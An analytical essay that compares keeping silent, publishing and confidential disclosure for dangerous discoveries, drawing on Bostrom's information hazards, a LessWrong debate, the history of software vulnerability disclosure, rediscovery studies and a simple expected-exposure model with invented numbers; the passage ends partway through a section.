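# What to do with a dangerous discovery: tell nobody, tell everyone, or tell those who can fix it

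## The three choices and the argument behind them

A person who discovers something dangerous has to decide whom to tell. Suppose a biologist realises, in the course of ordinary work, that anyone with widely available equipment could start a deadly new pandemic. As far as she knows, nobody else has noticed. She can keep the finding to herself, in which case it may stay unknown for decades, or someone less scrupulous may discover it next year. She can publish it, but then people who could work on a defence will learn of it at the same time as people who might want to use it. Or she can tell a health agency in confidence and hope that it can develop a remedy and keep the finding secret while it does.

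The usual name for this kind of danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from falsehoods, such as a mistaken report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. It also excludes harm from orders, such as a dictator's command to invade, because that harm does not come from anyone learning a fact. *What are information hazards?*, a forum post on Bostrom's concept, corrects people who use the term only for knowledge that hurts whoever has it. It notes that in the most worrying cases the victims are other people, who may never have heard of the finding. Bostrom set out to catalogue such risks and said he would not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling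 something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

The discoverer is the person or group with the finding. Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once. Responsible disclosure means telling a recipient first and the public later, usually by a deadline. The recipient may be a software maker, a coordinating body or a government agency. An authority is a recipient with official power to act on the finding or control its spread. In partial disclosure, discoverers publish a warning, proof that they have a finding, or some of the details, but hold back what an attacker would need.

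Ideally, the discoverer would tell only the people who will use the knowledge well. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who study information systems, explain in the LSE Business Review why this rarely works for software flaws. Trustworthy people can't be cleanly separated from the rest, and anyone who receives the information may pass it on. A fix takes time to reach every affected machine, and attackers don't wait for it. Some may already have found the flaw themselves. Ransbotham and Mitra also ask whom, if anyone, a scientist should tell after discovering how to create a deadly disease.

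For that scientist, much depends on whether the finding is fixable, meaning that the right people can prevent its harm once they know of it. For example, the maker of a faulty lock can redesign it. A finding is unfixable if no remedy exists or none can arrive in time. The discoverer of an unfixable finding gains little by telling anyone and may lose a great deal. Unfortunately, she may not be able to tell which kind she has.

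### A case against secrets

In November 2023 a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, a forum that often discusses reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued that most secrecy about dangerous discoveries is pointless. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (MadHatter, 2023) begins with the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead. MadHatter infers that a secret is stable only if zero people, one person or everyone knows it, and that a secret known to any other number will eventually reach everyone. MadHatter adds a second rule of thumb, that nothing can be very dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works. If both rules hold, a small group that guards a dangerous secret protects nobody, since the secret will come out and will then no longer be very dangerous. The group gains only a head start over everyone else, which is why MadHatter calls such secrecy "basically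 just a power play". MadHatter concludes that discoverers who know or strongly suspect that someone else has the finding have a duty to broadcast it, after some process of responsible disclosure with the local government.

The argument depends heavily on the word "stable". MadHatter admits that other people may care more about the difference between a secret that lasts for ever and one that lasts a long time, and they have good reason to. If the biologist's finding stays hidden for twenty years, that allows twenty more years of work on vaccines and on early detection of outbreaks. The duty to broadcast also applies only if somebody else already knows. A sole discoverer is at one of the stable numbers, so the argument gives her no reason to speak. If she goes to the government, she raises the number of holders from one to several and, by MadHatter's own rule, starts the leak. MadHatter guessed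 correctly that the main point of disagreement with other readers was the claim that universal knowledge makes a thing safe. The section on telling everyone tests that claim.

Steven Byrnes, another member of the forum, pressed MadHatter on the pandemic case in the comments. He imagined that the expert contacts the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency. Its officials reply that they have worked on pandemic defence for decades and will not finish soon, that the method needs only common equipment and so leaves them nothing to regulate, and that publication would be a catastrophe. Byrnes asked how long the expert should wait before publishing anyway. MadHatter answered that if the agency refused to engage in good faith, the starting point would be 90 days, the customary period for software flaws. If it did engage, MadHatter would wait as long as it asked, unless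 it seemed to be stalling for its own advantage. The resulting rule was "90 days, plus or minus a few decades". Byrnes thought the expert should never publish.

A deadline is meant to make the recipient hurry, so it serves no purpose where hurrying cannot produce a remedy. Setting the deadline at a range of decades comes close to conceding this. MadHatter eventually agreed that the post had left out something important about disclosure to governments, but stood by most of the rest.

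### The repaired argument

Martin Randall, reviewing *My Mental Model of Infohazards* for the forum's retrospective on 2023, said that it had clarified his thinking but that its reasoning did not all hold up. MadHatter had compared people who hoard dangerous secrets to black holes that only ever grow. If secrets leak as readily as the opening joke implies, Randall objected, nobody can hoard them for long. He then sketched what he considered a better argument for a similar conclusion. It has four premises, here in plainer words:

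1. A secret that more than one person holds will get out.
2. If unfixable hazards exist, humanity is already extinct and does not know it yet.
3. A single person is not clever enough to tell a fixable hazard from an unfixable one.
4. The authorities with the power to limit the harm do not share the discoverer's values.

Randall keeps the premise about leaks word for word from the original post. It counts against silence when other people already have the finding, because one discoverer's discretion cannot stop the others from talking. It also counts against responsible disclosure, since the recipient may talk too. Taken literally, the premise is too strong to be much use, because some groups keep secrets for years, and a leak in thirty years hardly matters if the fix takes three months. The discoverer needs to know how fast secrets leak compared with how fast someone can act on them.

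The claim about extinction is the strangest of the four, and Randall does not explain it. Perhaps he means that people are always searching and secrets always leak, so anything that could destroy humanity and had no remedy would already have done so. The words "we just don't know it" suggest a bleaker reading, that if such a thing exists, someone will find it and the outcome will be the same whatever any one discoverer does. On either reading, the discoverer can set aside the unfixable case and plan for the fixable one. Neither argument is convincing as it stands. Past survival is weak evidence about methods that new equipment made possible last year. And even if a disaster is certain eventually, people have reason to care whether it comes next year or in fifty years.

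Randall's definitions also leave a gap. He defines a "hard" (unfixable) hazard as information that *reliably* causes catastrophe and allows no mitigation, and a "soft" (fixable) hazard as information that risks catastrophe but allows mitigation. The pandemic recipe as Byrnes describes it fits neither definition, because no one can neutralise it, yet it causes no catastrophe while only careful people know it. Its discoverer still couldn't fix it, and humanity's continued existence is no evidence against such information. The argument therefore leaves out the case in which a mistake would do the most harm.

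If the premise about extinction were secure, there would be no unfixable hazards left to worry about, and the premise about individual judgement would add almost nothing. It matters more to anyone who doubts the extinction premise. A discoverer may bury a finding that a specialist could have dealt with in a week, or publish one because she wrongly believes that somebody will surely find a cure. Both mistakes are easier to make alone, which is a reason to consult somebody. The danger grows when several well-meaning people independently hold the same finding and any of them can publish, because the most optimistic of them then decides for all. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

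The deadline is needed because the authorities may not be trustworthy. If the health agency wanted what the biologist wants, she could hand over the finding and leave the timing to the agency. A misaligned authority, one whose aims differ from hers, may neglect the finding, hoard it or exploit it, and a promise to publish later limits how long it can do so. But the same distrust, taken further, is a reason not to tell the authorities first, because an authority intent on exploiting the finding would get a head start. How much weight this objection deserves depends on the agency and the finding. Byrnes thought it absurd to fear that the CDC would release a pandemic. MadHatter mostly agreed, and was thinking more of American intelligence agencies and of what a government with a monopoly on powerful language models might do to public opinion.

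Randall concludes from the four premises that responsible disclosure "seems favored". He names one main exception, a world in which people know that humanity will die out within a decade anyway and want to live their last years in peace. He leaves the expected values "as an exercise for the reader". The premises conflict, because leaky secrets and untrustworthy authorities are reasons not to confide in a recipient, while the limits of one person's judgement are a reason to do so. Deciding which reasons prevail requires an estimate of how large each effect is. The following sections attempt that estimate and test each premise.

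### Where the three positions come from

People in computer security had this argument first, and the forum writers borrowed much of their vocabulary. In an essay that the Linux news site LWN reproduced in 2001, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled that secrecy about flaws was the norm in the early years of computing. Whoever found a flaw quietly told the vendor, and in theory the vendor fixed it. After 1988 people could also report flaws to the new Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), whose staff checked the report, alerted the vendors and published once a fix was available. Discoverers kept flaws secret only from the public, since they told the vendor or CERT, and they set no deadline.

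Meanwhile, specialists told each other about flaws. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* dates one exclusive mailing list, Zardoz, to 1989, and describes members so wary that they only hinted at what they had found.

Outsiders found the official notices nearly as cryptic. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained that after reading a CERT advisory he often still could not tell what the bug was. That left administrators of non-standard systems unable to judge whether they were at risk. Vixie (1994) defended CERT in the same thread, arguing that it had done a good service if it reached the vendors before everybody knew. Yet he also said that attackers typically find a hole and use it widely before any defender notices, which would mean that secrecy mostly kept information from defenders.

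The thread ran on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin had started on 5 November 1993 as an alternative to such advisories. In *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of that decade's hackers, Goerzen and Coleman describe the list as a major node of what came to be called the full-disclosure movement. Nobody vetted posts until June 1995, when Chasin introduced moderation to reduce the noise. The Bugtraq (1995) welcome message promised detailed discussion of security holes, including how to exploit and fix them. Supporters argued that administrators could now defend themselves against methods already circulating underground, and that publicity forced vendors to act. Opponents replied that the list equipped attackers, and some called the pressure on vendors extortion.

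Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that by then ran the Bugtraq mailing list, made the most complete case for full disclosure. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, finds two flaws in private reporting. It assumes that the honest reporter was the first to find the hole, when attackers have often known about it for months or years. Methods of attack also tend to surface between the private report and the repair, either through a leak or because someone else has found the same hole. Rauch was an interested party and relied on experience rather than counts. He also used "full disclosure" more loosely than later writers, who use it to mean publishing everything at once. He noted that posters to Bugtraq were always encouraged to notify the vendor first, so in practice the open list overlapped with the later compromise between secrecy and openness.

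The dispute intensified in 2001, after a series of destructive computer worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001) blamed security researchers for giving the worms' creators the instructions they needed. Culp managed security response at Microsoft, whose products had suffered badly. The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked his call for "responsible disclosure", while nearly everyone else criticized it. Elias Levy, the moderator of Bugtraq, had answered much of Culp's charge two months earlier in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001). He pointed out that the Code Red worm descended from an earlier one whose creator had exploited a flaw with no published details. He also expected any closed group of trusted experts to leak information, and a larger group to leak more.

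In February 2002, Christey and Wysopal (2002) proposed a written compromise, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. By "responsible" they meant that the parties follow a common procedure that is formal and repeatable. The reporter checks that the flaw is real and new, then notifies the vendor. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw, and develops and tests a repair. They withhold the information until the repair is ready, then release both together. A third-party coordinator may help verify the claim or settle disputes.

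The proposal did not end the argument. Its authors withdrew it from the task force within weeks (Fisher 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*). That July, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (Rose 2002) announced an unmoderated rival to Bugtraq for people who thought the old list had got worse.

The phrase remained in use after the draft and spread beyond software. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, it called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term that *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces to computer security. In that field, the procedure relies on a vendor who made the faulty product and can usually repair it. The biologist's pandemic has no maker, and the agency she would notify may be unable to fix the problem.

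## What to find out before telling anyone

Before the biologist contacts anyone, she should work out which part of her finding is dangerous, whether anyone can defend against it and how soon, who else is likely to find it, and whether she is right. Her answers will be rough, but she will need them to compare the three choices using the formula in the next section.

### Which part is dangerous

Bostrom distinguishes hazards by the kind of information people share. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can work out in detail. One of his examples is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Merely showing that such a bomb works also helps imitators, because they then know it can be done.

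Facts that anyone can look up may still be dangerous to discuss. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and does not know which would work best, so experts who worry aloud about one of them shorten his search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme.

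A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person who makes it. Bostrom gives the example of a subject that attracts cranks. Serious academics avoid it for fear of looking like cranks themselves, so the subject loses its best researchers. The biologist has a similar problem, because a stranger who tells a health agency that she knows how to start a deadly pandemic may sound like a crank.

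What the discoverer can safely say depends on the type of hazard. If the danger is in the data, she can describe the problem in general terms and withhold the details. If it is in the idea, even a vague warning may give away the dangerous part. With an attention hazard, even a public plea for silence can do harm, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may infer that the idea is valuable.

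Lewis and colleagues compare the knowledge an attacker lacks to the missing pieces of a puzzle. The most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to discover, which could be a broadly useful innovation or the practical know-how for a technique rather than an experimental result. People often assume instead that the danger lies in the technical details, perhaps because the details took most of the work. So the discoverer should ask what an attacker who read her paper would still lack.

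Another common mistake is to treat anything already public as harmless. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarises a forum post on information hazards that warns against assuming a fact is widely known because you know it. The post's example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been possible but happened repeatedly only after the news publicised it.

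### Whether anyone can defend against it

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. To judge the benefit to defenders, they consider whether defenders would have learned of the problem anyway, whether defenders can use the information, and how many more people would start looking for a solution. They also ask whether an effective solution exists and what it would cost to get it to everyone at risk.

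Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less than it might seem. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for publishing, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

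The same habits worked badly for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He said no simple remedy was fully effective except giving up master keys. Owners could learn of the weakness from his paper, but somebody would have had to replace the locks by hand.

Research on uranium enrichment is even less like the software case, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone shelter from a nuclear bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing it in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own. They add that some basic facts about the bomb, such as the danger of fallout, do help defenders. A discoverer may therefore be able to share what a defence requires without revealing how the weapon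 works.

Publishing a dangerous finding about a virus protects people mainly by leading to a vaccine, but for some viruses, such as HIV, every attempt at a vaccine has failed. Defenders may still be able to use such a finding in other ways. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported an engineered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. People feared that a similar change would let smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine. The Australian government thought publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise do something similar to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. Critics replied that the paper presented only a danger. Lewis and colleagues report that other experts thought it had helped defenders by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues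 themselves say that "raising the alarm" has to meet a higher standard as a reason to publish when the worst case is a threat to civilisation.

In 2011 two laboratories reported work suggesting that the H5N1 strain of bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, could become transmissible between mammals. Publishing the mutations would help health officials recognize dangerous wild strains, but would also show a malicious reader what to build. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors. Secrecy would then help a bad actor too, because officials would be less able to spot a dangerous strain emerging in the wild.

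Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. They thought this was unsafe because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded, from the evidence available in early 2020, that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI. The systems they discuss are now old, but their point about habits does not depend on them.

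So the discoverer's own field is a poor guide to how quickly someone can fix the problem she found. She can also easily underestimate the delay by counting only the time it takes to develop a fix. A vaccine protects nobody while it sits in a laboratory, so the relevant delay lasts until most of the people at risk have received it.

### Who else will find it, and when

If attackers would find the same thing anyway, keeping it secret protects people only until they do. The yearly rate at which they would find it independently is called the rediscovery rate. Hardly anyone has measured it outside software, where companies keep records of who reported what.

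The measurements grew out of a dispute about whether looking for flaws does any good. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching them had little long-term value. That depends largely on rediscovery, because reporting a flaw nobody else would have found prevents no attack and may inspire one. Andy Ozment answered him in 2005 by counting how often Microsoft credited more than one discoverer in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) give the average as just under 8% in *Taking Stock*.

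Two larger studies followed in 2017. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used private records from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for "zero-day" flaws (flaws with no public fix). Ablon and Bogart measured the share of these flaws that other people had since found and disclosed. The median share was 5.76% over a one-year interval and 0.87% over 90 days. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share reached 40%.

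Herr and colleagues started from the records of software makers instead. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the fix became public.

| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Flaws with a second discoverer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
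| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. When the study first appeared in July 2017, The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gave the range as 15 to 20%. Herr and colleagues then discovered that many "duplicates" in Chrome's database came from Google's automatic testing system, or from the same person reporting a flaw twice. After they checked the entries by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

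The two studies still differ by a factor of two, partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws they could exploit, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that people with that aim search in different places and use different methods than people who intend to report what they find. Flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders stayed secret for only 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 years for the whole collection. The method of counting also matters. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that roughly 14% became public each year, more than double the headline figure from the same data. The headline figure is a median over intervals that varied so widely that their standard deviation (6.79 points) is larger than the median.

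Herr and colleagues compare their percentages with RAND's as if both were yearly rates, which is doubtful. Theirs is the share of flaws that somebody else reported between the first report and the public fix, a period that is often much shorter than a year. Suppose rediscovery happens at a constant yearly rate r. The share s of flaws that others find within w years is then

s = 1 − e^(−rw), so that r = −ln(1 − s) / w.

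With s at 12.7% and a window of a full year, r is about 0.14. If the typical window was 90 days, r is about 0.55, and the discoverer could expect someone else to make the same discovery in less than two years. RAND's yearly figure gives about 0.06. A careful person could defend any value between 0.06 and 0.55 from these two studies, and her choice between speaking and staying silent may well depend on which one she picks.

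Neither study counts flaws that attackers found and kept secret. RAND's summary says that outsiders had "discovered" 5.7% of the stockpile after a year, but the data include only what outsiders discovered and then made public. Software makers' records also omit some honest finders. In 2014, two groups found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one of them. Both omissions hide rediscoveries, so the true rates are probably higher than the counts suggest.

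For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. That figure is partly an artefact, because the count stops once a fix is public. A discoverer should still ask what led her to the flaw, since a new tool or a recent change in the program may have led others there in the same month. The flaw's severity may also help a little in judging whether someone else will find it. Bugcrowd, a firm that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a second finder, against 28.1% in the next most severe category. Ablon and Bogart, however, found no feature that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret.

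Both data sets end by 2017, well before anyone could ask a language model to search a program for flaws. Herr and colleagues argue that a widely available tool makes rediscovery more likely, since attackers can run it too, and language models are widely available. If thousands of people use the same few models to search the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Someone who found a flaw that way in 2026 should therefore assume a higher rediscovery rate than either study gives, though there is no way to work out from the studies how much higher. Someone who found a flaw through months of unusual work by hand has better reason to expect to be the only one who knows about it.

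Outside software, the discoverer has to use what the finding required to estimate how soon others will make it. The wait is likely to be long if it took rare expertise or a counterintuitive step, and short if it came from a well-funded race or an instrument that went on sale last year. She also has to consider which attackers could make the discovery without her. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a finding but couldn't make it themselves, and publication helps these people most. Lewis and colleagues conclude that sharing an easy discovery adds little risk if the only plausible attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably have it already. If attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery is risky, since many of them would never have made it on their own, however obvious it seemed to the discoverer.

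Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the tempting argument that they should publish first because somebody else soon will, and ask instead what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That seems right for a field in which everybody can make the same excuse, but too strict for a discoverer who knows that a rival's paper appears on Monday. Gregory Lewis, in remarks that Nonlinear collected, makes roughly this exception. He would delay wide disclosure for as long as possible unless somebody else's is known to be imminent, rather than merely possible.

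### Whether the finding is real

A programmer who suspects a security flaw can test it. Many bugs don't affect security, and some real vulnerabilities are no use to an attacker. The usual proof is a working exploit, which took BUSBY's developers a median of 22 days to build. A biologist can't conclusively test a recipe for a pandemic without causing one, so she has to rely on argument, and experts can get this wrong. The discoverers who withheld a toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it, but other laboratories later found that they did.

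Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. They add that this uncertainty makes information about the size of the hazard very valuable. For the biologist, the most useful thing to learn may be whether the danger she found can be fixed.

Randall's extinction premise, from his reply to MadHatter, would spare her the trouble if humanity's survival showed that no unfixable hazards exist. Bostrom's later essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) helps to test this by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, and it cannot put a ball back.

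A run of safe draws is only weak evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one dangerous discovery in a hundred is black and that humanity has made fifty dangerous discoveries. The chance of surviving all fifty is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Someone who began by thinking this urn and an urn with no black balls equally likely would, after fifty safe draws, give the harmless urn a probability of only 62%.

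Even that small shift may be too large. If a black ball had come up, nobody would be here to count the draws. Survivors see only safe draws whichever urn they have, so on this argument they cannot use those draws to work out which urn it is. Philosophers disagree about how far this argument holds. One challenge to it is that a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, yet he may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The biologist does not have to settle the disagreement, because her evidence is weak at best.

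Nuclear weapons also count against the premise. Several governments know how to build them and no adequate defence exists, but humanity is still here. The reason, as Lewis and colleagues mention in passing, is that only large, state-like actors can make such weapons, even with perfect knowledge. Randall could answer that this knowledge is not "hard" in his sense, because it does not *reliably* cause catastrophe. But in that case reliability depends on the cost of materials and equipment, and costs fall. A finding that was harmless in 1990 can become unfixable in the full sense when the equipment needed to use it gets cheap enough.

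The biologist should therefore look for what still prevents her discovery from causing harm. The equipment is already widely available, so the main barrier may be that other people don't know what she knows. She can't rule out that the problem is unfixable, and she can still speak later if she keeps quiet while she investigates, but she can't take back what she has published.

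## Comparing the expected harm of the three choices

Randall left the expected values for his readers to work out, and a small model is enough for a first attempt. It measures harm by exposure, the expected number of years in which attackers know the finding and no fix exists. The numbers are invented, so the model shows which facts the choice depends on, not what any real discoverer should do.

### Building the model

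Suppose attackers who don't yet know the finding have the same chance of learning it each year, and call the yearly rate g. The probability that they know it after u years is 1 − e^(−gu). Adding up that probability from today until time t gives the expected exposure over the period:

X(g,t) = t − (1 − e^(−gt))/g.

The subtracted term is the average time the secret lasts within the period, and exposure is the rest. At a rate of 0.1 per year, a secret lasts an average of 6.32 of the next ten years, leaving 3.68 years of exposure.

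The discoverer also needs a horizon, H, the number of years the finding would stay dangerous if nobody fixed it. If she tells nobody, attackers can learn it only through rediscovery, at rate r, so the expected harm is X(r, H). This harm is the same whether or not the finding is fixable, because nobody who could fix it knows about it. If she tells everyone, attackers know at once, and exposure lasts until the fix arrives, or for all H years if there is no fix. If she tells a recipient in confidence, the leak rate k adds to r. The expected harm is then X(r + k, t), where t is the time the recipient needs for a private fix, or X(r + k, H) if no fix is possible.

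Let H be 10 years, r 0.1 and k 0.2. Let a fix take 0.2 years (about ten weeks) after publication and 0.5 years after a private report. The public fix is faster because publicity puts pressure on whoever has to make it. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* cites early evidence that immediate publication made software makers more likely to produce a patch, and to produce it sooner. The recipient is reliable here, meaning it starts work at once and does not exploit the finding.

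| Choice | Exposure if fixable (years) | Exposure if unfixable (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Tell everyone | 0.2 | 10 |
| Tell a reliable recipient | 0.036 | 6.83 |

The smallest figure, 0.036 years, is about 13 days. It is small because attackers would have to learn the secret during the half year of repair work, and could then use it only until the repair was finished. For short repair times, exposure is roughly gt²/2, so a recipient who takes twice as long leaves people exposed for almost four times as long.

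The discoverer doesn't know which column applies to her finding. Let s be the probability that it is fixable. Telling the reliable recipient then has an expected harm of 0.036s + 6.83(1 − s), which is less than the 3.68 expected from silence when s exceeds 0.46. Telling everyone has an expected harm of 0.2s + 10(1 − s), which is less than 3.68 when s exceeds 0.65. Telling the reliable recipient is better than telling everyone whatever s is, because it does less harm in both columns.

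A programmer who is 95% sure that the maker can repair a flaw would expect 0.38 years of exposure from telling the maker, 0.69 from publishing and 3.68 from silence. If the biologist gives her pandemic finding only a one in five chance of being fixable, she would expect 5.47 years of exposure from telling the health agency, 8.04 from publishing and still 3.68 from silence.

Her estimate of s should depend on the particular recipient as well as the problem. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a discussion of research ethics, considers what to do after finding private keys or sensitive remarks in publicly posted papers. Someone warned about an exposed key can revoke it, but a warning may only distress someone who can do little about the exposure. The paper's criteria therefore include "whether recipients can meaningfully respond", along with the severity of the harm and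 the finder's confidence. For the purposes of the table, a flaw that its maker could repair in a week is unfixable if the discoverer can reach only people with no access to the code.

### What moves the answer

The thresholds depend heavily on the invented numbers. The next table shows how they shift when one number changes and the others stay the same. "Never" means that publishing has a higher expected harm than silence even if a fix is certain.

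| Change | Telling the recipient beats silence if s exceeds | Telling everyone beats silence if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Leak rate k = 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Rediscovery rate r = 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| r = 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| r = 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Horizon H = 2 years | 0.67 | Never |
| H = 50 years | 0.14 | 0.20 |

If the recipient leaks a tenth as often (k = 0.02), they are worth telling even about a finding that probably can't be fixed. An unfixable finding then leads to 4.18 years of exposure after a confidential report, slightly more than the 3.68 years under silence. A mistaken estimate of s therefore does much less harm when the recipient is discreet.

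The rediscovery rate matters even more. As it rises from 0.06 to 0.55, the range that the software studies leave open, the first threshold falls from 0.62 to 0.06. Two discoverers who both think a fix has one chance in three could read the same studies and reasonably make different choices, one staying silent and the other telling the recipient. At r = 1, attackers would make the same discovery within a year on average, so silence prevents little harm and the discoverer should tell the recipient unless she is almost certain that nothing can be done. A rate that high is now plausible for some software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) writes about Samba, a file-sharing program, and estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs are reported more than once.

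At extreme rates, publishing can also do less expected harm than telling only the recipient. If r and k together exceed about 2.25, attackers learn a fixable finding within a few months on average, and the half year of private work then causes more exposure than ten weeks in public. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* finds a similar condition in a game between software makers, users and a hacker, where disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws costs the hacker little.

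The result also depends on the horizon, which is how long people will keep using the faulty program. If everyone will have stopped within two years, silence leads to 0.19 years of exposure, slightly less than the 0.2 years that publication causes even when a fix is certain. Over fifty years, attackers will almost surely find the flaw, and silence only postpones a long exposure that a fix would have prevented. A discoverer who cares less about distant harm than about present harm should give the later years less weight, which has much the same effect as shortening the horizon.

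### When a fix does not end the harm

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the same choices for software and came out much closer to silence. He imagined the first person anywhere to find a flaw in a popular program. If she reports it, the maker releases a patch and a public notice together. Attackers learn of the flaw from them and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Call that damage C_pub. If she keeps quiet, no damage follows unless attackers rediscover the flaw, with probability p. In that case users suffer C_pub eventually, plus the damage C_priv that the attackers do before anyone else notices. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

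p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 0.8. Rescorla's data on discovered flaws showed only weak signs that the supply was running out, so he could not rule out a p close to zero. He then made the assumption most favourable to reporting, that attackers eventually find every flaw. Silence would still delay the damage, and economists usually give less weight to later costs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting would be worthwhile only if a discovery by attackers did at least 12% more damage than a report by an honest researcher. At 12% a year, it would have to do about 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was so large.

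Not everyone accepted such a small p. In an exchange with Rescorla (2004), Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his long experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Ozment took his own count of rediscovered Microsoft flaws, about 8%, as evidence that disclosure might be best after all. With p at 8%, Rescorla's inequality would justify reporting only if private attacks did twelve times the damage of public ones. But Ozment's count covers only the period in which Microsoft was preparing each patch, often a few months, while p covers the whole life of the program and must be higher.

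The exposure model favours telling more than Rescorla does, mainly because it assumes that exposure stops when the fix arrives. In Rescorla's account, most of the attacks begin when the fix is released. There is evidence for this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which selected firms used an advanced AI model to look for flaws. The paper cites earlier research showing that both disclosure and the release of a fix make attacks more frequent in the short run. Bagnall adds that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a fix.

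Suppose that 10% of the people at risk never receive the fix and that attackers learn from its release what to look for. For a fixable finding, average exposure among everyone at risk after a report to the recipient rises from 0.036 years to 0.99, and the threshold for telling the recipient rises from 0.46 to 0.54. If more than about 38% never receive the fix, silence is the better choice even when the discoverer is certain that the recipient can produce one.

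Some products come close to that case. Byrnes, arguing with MadHatter, gave the example of an unpatchable software flaw in equipment that hospitals and electric grids use. Makers can also deliberately leave a flaw in place. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that automated search has made flaws so easy to find that the share of flaws makers repair before release now matters more than the number they know about. A recipient who already has a long list of known flaws may add the new one to the end of it.

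### When defenders find out anyway

The model also assumes that if the discoverer stays silent, nobody ever repairs a fixable finding, even while attackers are using it. Rescorla thought this unlikely for software, because an attacker who breaks into enough machines will eventually hit one whose owner is watching. He quoted an estimate of about a month between discovery by attackers and public disclosure.

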